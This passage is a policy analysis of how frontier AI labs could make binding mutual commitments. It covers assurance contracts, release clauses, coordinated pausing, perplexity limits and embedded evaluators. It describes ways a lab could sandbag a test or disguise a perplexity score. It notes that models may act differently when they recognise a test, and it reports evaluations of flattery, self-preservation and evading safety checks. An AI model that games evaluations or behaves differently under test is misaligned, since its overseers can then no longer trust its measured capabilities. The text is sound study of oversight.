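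Economists call this kind of promise an assurance contract. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) analysed a version with money in *Provision of Public Goods: Fully Implementing the Core through Private Contributions*. In the simplest case, a group decides whether to buy one thing they will all share, such as a street light. Everyone names a contribution at the same time. If the total covers the cost, the group buys the light, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Bagnoli and Lipman show that if the players avoid choices that could only hurt them, and allow for small mistakes by the others, they buy the light whenever it is worth more to them together than it costs.

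Contributors in this model pledge without seeing the other pledges, but they know what the light is worth to each other and trust the collector to count the money and return it if there is too little. Labs could have a third party do the collector's job by holding the signatures and announcing when there were four. But labs know far less about each other's thresholds, and a lab that has signed must keep holding back month after month, whereas a contributor pays only once. An assurance contract can therefore bring labs into an agreement, but it isn't enough to keep them in it.

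Tabarrok (1998), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, proposed eliminating the equilibrium in which nobody signs by having the organiser pay those who signed if too few others did. Signatories already lose nothing if the agreement fails, so even a small payment would make signing better than staying out.

Promises can achieve much more if each can respond to the exact content of the other. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) prove this for two players in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*. Before the game, each player submits a binding "commitment device", something like a short computer program that reads the other player's device and then chooses a move. One such device holds back if the other lab has submitted the same device, and otherwise escalates. If both labs submit it, both hold back and get 3. If only one lab submits it, that lab escalates and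 the other gets at most 1. Holding back is therefore stable even in a prisoner's dilemma that the labs play only once.

The wording of these commitments has to be exact. If each lab promises to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both hold back or both escalate. If one promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by allowing only commitment devices that always produce a definite move.

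They prove that with suitable devices the players can reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lab can secure 1 by escalating, so the labs could agree on 3 each. They could also agree that both hold back half the time and A alone escalates the other half, which gives A an average of 3.5 and B an average of 1.5, still more than B would get in a race. Conditional commitments can therefore support lopsided terms as well as fair ones, and a lab strong enough to write the first draft might get terms that favor it.

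The theorem requires more visibility than an assurance contract does, because each device must read the other in full. It also requires that neither player can change its device afterwards. Labs publish their promises, but most of the conduct those promises cover happens inside the company, and each lab can rewrite its own promises. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July.

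### When one lab leaves

Once the agreement among A, B, C and D is in force, the effect of one of them leaving depends on how many partners each of the others requires. The table compares the original thresholds with a stricter agreement in which all four require three partners.

| Lab that leaves | Labs that stay, original thresholds | Labs that stay, all require three partners |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
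| B | None | None |
| C | A and B | None |
| D | A, B and C | None |

The agreement depends most on its most willing members. With the original thresholds, if A leaves, D has only two partners and leaves too. C then has only B and also leaves, so B is alone. If D is the first to leave, the other three carry on.

That resilience benefits D, which can leave, escalate and still enjoy the restraint of A, B and C. Under the stricter agreement, D's exit releases everyone from their commitments, so D loses all of its partners' restraint, which is a much better deterrent.

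The stricter agreement is also more likely to collapse by accident. Suppose each lab has a 2 per cent chance each month of dropping out for its own reasons or wrongly appearing to have broken the rules, and that labs never return. The stricter agreement, which any exit can end, has a 38 per cent chance of lasting a year. With the original thresholds, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least A and B are still in the agreement after a year. If all four labs required two partners instead of three, the agreement would have an 80 per cent chance of lasting a year, but the first lab to leave would again lose nothing. Partners can make the agreement more durable and still deter exits to some extent by requiring good evidence of a breach before anyone is free to leave, although collecting that evidence lengthens the detection lag.

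### Release clauses

A release clause frees a lab from its promise if a rival acts in a stated way. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a detailed one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model whose dangerous capabilities it rates "High", and during development as well if it rates them "Critical". If another developer develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and it can then make the change only if it

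- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that *releases* a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one. The difference matters to partners who worry about secret training, because under the framework a rival's unreleased model could free OpenAI from a commitment, if OpenAI could confirm that the model existed.

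OpenAI's promise to remain the more careful of the two labs keeps it from becoming as reckless as its rival, but also makes this clause a weaker deterrent than a full return to racing. In the previous section's worked example, escalation left the guilty lab with a payoff of 1 a month after discovery. With a three-month detection lag, compliance held as long as the monthly chance that someone would end the race was no more than 16 per cent. If a milder response leaves the lab with 2 a month, that ceiling drops to about 8 per cent.

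In principle, the same condition prevents a spiral. If two labs both adopt the clause, neither can go below the other, so both must keep their safeguards at least slightly above those of the least careful lab outside. But this works only if the labs have accurate information about each other's safeguards. Suppose two labs both have safeguards worth 10 points, each underestimates the other's by 2, and each lowers its own to 1 point above its estimate. The first lab estimates 8 and drops to 9. The second then estimates 7 and drops to 8, the first estimates 6 and drops to 7, and the decline continues. Each step is small, so each might pass the test of not meaningfully increasing the risk. Rigorous confirmation is therefore the most important part of the clause, and joint review would make it easier.

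Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The three conditions do not clearly apply to that judgement, so a partner that releases a dangerous model could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without any public announcement.

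The clause may not last much longer. In May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for the evidence a lab should have before continuing a frontier training run, and said it was working on a framework to codify them. As of 4 December, no rewritten Preparedness Framework is publicly known, so the April 2025 wording appears to stand. OpenAI has also sometimes held back for reasons unrelated to rivals. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions pauses in internal training and the decision to withhold GPT‑6.1 Astra until it met the company's own standards.

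Google DeepMind has reserved more freedom for itself. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It did not name the organisations or promise to confirm anything before relying on this clause. A partner could not tell which act would release DeepMind from its commitments, so the clause does little to deter any particular act. DeepMind published a further version in September 2025, so the current wording may differ.

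Anthropic's version is in an appendix to the February 2026 policy. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| What Anthropic's competitors are doing | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
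| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one has or will soon have one, and cannot make that argument | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's table, but it follows from the other two. It matters most here because it describes a partner that has escalated. One reckless lab near the frontier is enough to cancel both commitments to delay, whatever the rest do. This may deter partners somewhat, because a lab that escalates would free Anthropic to do the same. But a lab outside the group can cancel the commitments just as easily, and no threat from the partners would stop it.

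Uncertainty also favours release, because with a detection lag of several months, Anthropic might never have "clear evidence" that nobody else is close to such a model. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It promises to use its best judgement, which may not reassure a nervous partner.

The three commitments were unchanged in version 3.4, in July. Anthropic had added in April that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which softens the last row but is not a promise. It also changed what counts as highly capable. In February, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the test was whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether automation had plausibly doubled the rate of progress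 and seemed likely to speed it up further. Anthropic says, believably, that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". But a partner whose own restraint depended on Anthropic's would have had no say in the trigger, which changed twice in five months.

That trigger may matter soon. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capability, so the finding does not show that the company has crossed it.

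### Pausing together after a failed test

All the arrangements so far respond to what a rival decides to do. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that labs respond to what any of them discovers. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
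3. The other developers hear about the result and pause related work as well.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

The third step is unusual. Normally a lab that finds a danger and stops falls behind, so it has reason to avoid looking for dangers or to keep quiet about them. If everyone stops, the lab keeps its position but still loses sales and time, and its partners have reason to resent it because its result stops their work too. A lab about to release a model loses the most from a pause and will probably argue hardest that the result doesn't apply to it.

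Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. The loosest relies on public pressure and obliges no lab to pause. A lab that wants to escalate can keep its test results private or pause in name only, and its partners have no agreement to hold it to. In the next version, the labs agree to pause under stated conditions. A lab that carries on when those conditions are met breaks the agreement, but its partners still depend on it to report its own failed test.

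A single auditor for all the labs would close much of that gap. The auditor would test every member's models, and all members would agree in advance to pause if any model failed. A lab could still hide a model from the auditor, but it could not hide a bad test result. This version comes closest to what the commitment folk theorem assumes, because one body can see whether the condition in everyone's promise holds. In the strictest version, which is the only one that could apply to lab E, the law requires labs to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

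Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but warn that an agreement among competitors to stop work could break antitrust law. Another gap is that a rule triggered when a model fails a test before release would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents did the damage during the test itself. Amodei wrote afterwards that every frontier company should "act as if" the incident had happened to it. Coordinated pausing rests on the same principle, but no lab had promised beforehand to act on it, so each decided for itself what to change.

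### Does a pledge that depends on every rival ever bind?

Anthropic made its broadest conditional statement in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. Lawfare quotes the main sentence, which says the company expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading labs verifiably did the same. The longer extract on Slashdot includes the precondition that developers have systems for checking that others around the world have really slowed or stopped, and that nobody is secretly using the slowdown to jump ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic also thought a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" to agree.

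The blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. The objection is serious, because a lab that never intends to stop can safely promise to stop once everyone else does, and be praised for it. The blog's author is not satisfied with the later steps either, and says that Anthropic's November delay "drops the rivals and keeps the exit", since Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

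The charge defeats only promises to stop if all the others stop. Such a promise is empty if E will never join, but A, B, C and D can all keep a promise to stop if any three others do, even while E carries on. The value of their agreement then depends on how dangerous E is, which is a real but separate problem. Unconditional promises are not obviously more likely to last. Anthropic's 2023 promise lasted until the company concluded that keeping it might mean stopping alone, and a conditional promise removes that reason for breaking it.

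A conditional pledge can also be useful before its condition holds. If D announces that it will join once three others have, A, B and C learn that their signatures could bring in a fourth lab. Once those three have signed, D can no longer cite its rivals as a reason to stay out. Whether a lab works to bring about the condition is also evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic said its research institute would help build the systems that a credible slowdown requires, and a lab that wanted the condition to fail would have little reason to help build them.

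The June wording still could not bind Anthropic, because Anthropic wrote only that it *expected* it would slow down, which is a forecast, and did not list the rivals that must join or define a slowdown. A pledge that could bind would be more specific. For instance, a lab might promise not to start a training run above a stated size before 1 June, provided that three named rivals make the same promise by 1 March and an evaluator they all accept confirms that they are keeping it. On 2 March anyone could check whether the three had signed, and a lab that started the run in April would have to explain why.

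## Choosing a common limit and a way to measure it

A promise not to start a training run "above a stated size" works only if the partners state the size and measure it the same way. Suppose several labs promise to stop before building a "dangerously capable" model, and one of them then trains a model that does most of its engineers' work. When its partners object, the lab answers that the model still fails at long research projects and so isn't dangerously capable. The partners cannot call this a breach because they never agreed what would count as one, so the threat of a penalty cannot deter it.

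Partners need a common limit, a measured level of capability or speed that they all agree not to pass until they have met a safety condition. But a lab can use the choice of measure to set terms that favor itself. A lab with few chips and efficient methods would gain from a limit on computing power, while a lab that relies on very large training runs would prefer almost any other kind. This bias can be hard to spot because the choice of measure looks like a technical detail.

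### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that labs compare how well their pretrained models predict text the models have never seen. Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and do most of this learning in pretraining, on a huge body of text. In post-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to make the model reason and carry out tasks. Pachocki wants to compare pretrained models because he thinks pretraining creates the intelligence and post-training draws it out.

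The usual score for this is log-perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is *e* to the power *L*. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a very short text, its log-perplexity is about 0.92. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Lower scores are better, so a limit on log-perplexity is a floor.

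Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of company code held out of training. Pachocki published these approximate scores. The middle column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model assigns to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
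|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 (recent models) | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 (one recent model) | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

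He argues that ordinary tests stop being useful as models improve. By the time of GPT-4, models had mastered most of the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Perplexity also measures the result of research whether people or AI models did the work. This matters to him because he thinks AI could suddenly produce a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with automation playing a smaller part so far.

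Pachocki wants labs to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window before anyone first uses one, and on how to attack each model's safety case, the developer's argument that the model is safe. He expects models in this window to be harder to audit and more aware of being tested. He also proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Labs would promise not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts and flag signs of misbehaviour.

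He did not propose 0.70 or any other number as the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the milestone, how labs would measure it or who would verify it.

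The missing milestone may be the most serious of these gaps. If the condition for crossing the limit is only "a successor to today's monitors", a lab in a hurry can build a slightly better monitor and declare the condition met. But a demanding milestone could keep the limit in place for years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and if he is right, every partner would have a growing reason to accept a weaker milestone.

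### Limits that evolve

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put the idea into an OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. The statement gives keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the two principles that Altman and Brockman want the industry to share. The first is that limits on how much smarter than people AI may become should evolve over time, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

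They call perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ and consider it, together with other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, since models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. In a post the same day, Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. He called this "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

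Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far as a criticism of evolving limits in general, because a speed limit that a council can raise still binds drivers until the council raises it. But individual drivers can't change the limit for themselves, and OpenAI has left out a similar rule for labs. Unless partners must agree to each change, any lab can move the limit when it gets close. The statement also combines two different quantities. Partners can't tell from a log-perplexity of 0.7 how far a model exceeds a person, so they would still have to decide which score corresponds to a gap that society would accept.

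### One limit, two tokenizers

A tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens, and each developer chooses its own. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out within hours of Pachocki's post that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is shorter and easier to predict, which lowers the average score per token. Comparing these averages directly would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than they are.

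For example, two labs might test equally good models on the same 12,000-byte text (a byte stores one letter of plain English). Lab A's tokens average four bytes and lab B's average three. Loss is measured in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the text | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Total loss on the text | 2,400 nats | 2,400 nats |
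| Loss per token (log-perplexity) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss per byte | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A floor of 0.7 nats per token stops B but lets A continue until its loss falls to 0.175 nats per byte, whereas B would have had to stop at about 0.233. A lab could also exploit the rule on purpose. If A switched to tokens averaging five bytes, its stopping point would move to 0.14 nats per byte, and it could train a considerably better model without breaking the agreement.

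A simple fix is for partners to measure every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on how each lab splits the text into tokens. Both labs then score 0.2 nats per byte, or about 0.29 bits per byte in the more common unit, so any floor on loss stops both or neither. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard.

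They were right about the arithmetic. Manheim also objected that a lab that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave the others to explain why its version needs adjusting to be fair. There is little sign that OpenAI meant to gain an advantage, since Pachocki's own list of weaknesses begins with the difficulty of comparing labs. But once the leading draft uses one company's units, a rival that objects can look as though it is trying to escape the limit.

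Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with one of OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, as saying that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Suleyman called this access "a special case" and said that labs might need to report bits per byte in future.

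Anthropic has not published its scores. Zvi suspects that securities law makes publishing them hard before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. He would at first accept scores that cannot be compared between labs, as long as each lab shows how its own models change. Partners could then cap how far each lab's score may fall in six months. They would not need a common test text, but each lab would have to keep its tokenizer and test fixed. The cap would also tend to preserve the current order of the labs, which the ones behind might refuse to accept.

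### What remains after the repair

The partners still have to choose which text to test models on. OpenAI's private code suits OpenAI, which can keep it out of training and cares a lot about programming. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that private data is attractive because models trained on much of the internet have often already seen public test questions or close variants of them, so a good score may reflect memory. But a lab that trains on less code would score worse on this test than its general ability warrants, so a floor would let it develop more general ability before reaching the limit. Pachocki says that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

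If a lab must stop once its model reaches a certain test score, training on leaked test text would make it stop too early, because the model would look more capable than it is. This would most likely hurt an honest lab that picked up the text by accident. A dishonest lab would want its model to score lower, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it would have a motive to train on the test and score higher. A neutral body could keep the text secret and run the test, though the partners would first have to agree on which body to use and give it access to their models.

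A lab can easily make its model look less capable than it is. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a lab could surely raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. For example, a lab could add a final step that moves 5 per cent of the model's probability from its real predictions to random guesses. This adds about 0.05 to its log-perplexity, enough to lift a score of 0.68 to 0.73, and the lab can remove the step after the test. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. An evaluator with access to the model's code would probably catch a step like this, but would find it much harder to catch a lab that had left material resembling the test out of its training data.

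Even an honest perplexity score leaves out much of what a model can do. Pachocki says that reasoning step by step at run time greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years apart with similar scores, and Zvi infers that nearly all of its progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a better score. A perplexity floor set a little below GPT-4's score might therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the later and more capable GPT-5.2. Measurement error could explain some of the flat stretch in scores, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics are unsure whether the chart corrects for this. Stein-Perlman and Manheim agree that a limit is not enough if it leaves post-training unrestricted.

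Perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. A second model gives the right answer 95 per cent on nine questions and 40 per cent on the tenth. It gets one wrong but has a much lower log-perplexity of 0.14. For a safety limit this is a smaller worry than post-training, because capabilities have in practice improved as perplexity has fallen. But partners should not assume that a small difference between two labs' scores means one lab's model is more dangerous.

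The size of each step is uncertain too. No model can score 0, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how much. Suppose the unpredictable part of OpenAI's test is 0.60. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 then removes a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of it. Pachocki expects smaller gains at low scores to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps. He also says that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which score. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is therefore an informed guess about where unexpected capabilities will next appear, and a cautious group would set its floor well above it.

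### Computing power and capability tests

Partners could instead cap the computing power used in a training run. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so a run far over the cap would be harder to hide than an altered test score. But as methods improve, the same cap allows more capable models. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after two years a lab at the cap can train a model that would originally have needed four times as much. Tenobrus, who works at the evaluator METR but was giving a personal view, prefers perplexity to computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from such efficiency gains. A partner could also train a model up to the cap and then use as much computing power again on post-training, or on letting the model reason for longer. Whether that breaks the promise depends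 on what counts as part of the run.

Stein-Perlman still ranks compute caps first. His main objection to a perplexity limit applies to any limit on finished models. While a lab stays under the limit, its researchers keep finding better methods, and it can use all of them at once when the limit lifts. He expects the pacing would probably end suddenly if China stole those methods. A cap on all the computing power a lab uses for AI research, including experiments, would slow the buildup of unused methods, although a lab could still label some experiments as product work.

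Amodei prefers limits on what models can do. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his outline for legislation would let an agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. Capability tests can cover what partners fear, such as breaking into computer systems or automating AI research, and they count the effects of post-training and reasoning, which perplexity misses. Their main drawback is that a lab often learns what a model can do only once the model exists, whereas it can follow log-perplexity throughout pretraining and stop before reaching the floor.

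A lab can stay under a capability threshold by testing its model badly. It could give the model few tools, little time to think or clumsy instructions, and truthfully report a low score. It could also divide dangerous skills between two models so that each stays under the threshold. Even an honest lab may get a misleading score, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in use. Partners can reduce these problems by fixing the test conditions in advance and letting an outside tester try to get the highest score possible.

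Each company has so far favoured the measure it knows best. OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years and was the first to publish it, while Anthropic has long based its policy on capability thresholds. Familiarity may explain these choices just as well as self-interest, but they still give each company a reason to distrust the other's proposal, particularly as OpenAI has not said where its floor should be and Anthropic, as Zvi complains, has not named a concrete alternative measure.

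### A waiting period

The last option is to limit speed by making a lab wait before a new model may help build its successor. Anthropic has begun a trial of this. Under the terms quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of every frontier lab. Diario TI reports that he proposes an initial 60 to 90 days for any much more capable model, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt from both Anthropic's wait and the legal one.

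Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that getting from the start of recursive self-improvement to the capability level that worries him would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. If each new model doubles the speed of research, they get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in seven with the new one, so each wait sets them back only seven days, and all six set them back 42. On the same assumptions, Amodei's 60 to 90 days would delay research by six to nine months in total. That would be a real slowdown, but shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

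A partner could comply and lose even less. Anthropic's wait begins when training ends, so a lab under the same rule could use the nearly finished model for research during the last weeks of training. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models that are *much* more capable, so a lab could release improvements in steps too small to qualify. The safety exemption gives a lab the most leeway, because better ways of monitoring or correcting a model can also make it more useful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capabilities work.

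A 14-day wait is also shorter than any detection lag considered above. If partners need a month to discover that a lab used its new model on the first day, the wait would end before they could object, and the lab would already have the results. A 90-day wait would leave them two months to respond. They could make the rule harder to evade by starting the clock when an outside evaluator registers the model as finished, and by counting several small improvements together. They could also add a second limit, such as a floor on perplexity or a cap on capabilities. A lab that passed off capabilities research as safety work might get through the waiting period, but if the research succeeded, its next model would still reach the second limit.

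## Setting up joint review of each other's work

Without joint review, a lab's partners could not tell if it started using a new model on the third day of a 14-day wait or disguised its score on a perplexity test. The partners have to agree on who carries out the review, what the reviewers may see, whom they may tell, and what happens after a bad finding. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access in the autumn of 2026, but each chose its own evaluators and negotiated its own terms with them. The lab under review therefore largely determines what a rival learns and how soon.

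### Who reviews

Rival labs can review each other directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. OpenAI says each lab ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. The labs published the results that August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, support for dangerous actions, self-preservation and the ability to get around safety checks. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but was worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Most of the models flattered users to some degree, with the exception of o3. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other’s AI Models* reports that they were good at obeying the right instruction when two conflicted, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against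 jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more but also made more things up.

VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's reason for the exercise, which was that designing such tests involves too many choices for any single team to explore. That is a good reason for labs to swap tests. But the exercise could do very little to restrain a partner, because it covered only models that customers were already using, so a lab secretly training a successor would have passed. The two labs also didn't trust each other much. Mezha notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a possible breach of its terms of use. The labs called the exercise a pilot, and when they opened their training runs to inspection in 2026, they admitted outsiders instead of each other.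 This is unsurprising, since an engineer who sees enough of a rival's training to detect a breach also sees enough to copy it.

One outsider can review several labs, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each lab, the labs approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then published a single report on all of them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a release, so the reviews could in principle catch a dangerous model that a lab only uses internally. A common reviewer also asks every lab the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare. METR's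 role is the closest so far to that of the single auditor in the coordinated pausing scheme, except that each lab kept control over what its rivals could read about it.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* recounts its reasoning that a big bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so the public needs somebody on the premises. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or decline to renew their contract. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* instead compare private AI auditors to accounting firms, which have a history of conflicts of interest with their clients. METR avoids the most obvious conflict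 by taking no money from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to enter.

Partners could remove that dependence without waiting for a regulator. They could draw up a list of evaluators they all accept and, whenever one lab is due for review, let the other labs choose from it. A lab that refused the evaluator would be rejecting its partners' choice, and they would notice at once.

### What the reviewers may see

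Amodei and Altman both promised access like an employee's. On 22 September OpenAI added that outsiders would assess its models during training as well as before release. In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) noted that OpenAI named no partner and set no terms.

Anthropic published its terms first, on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models stay off limits. Clubic explains that Anthropic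 fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. This exception could matter if partners agreed to avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read, because an evaluator might have to know the architecture to check that a lab had complied.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

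OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
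| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and stress-test its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |

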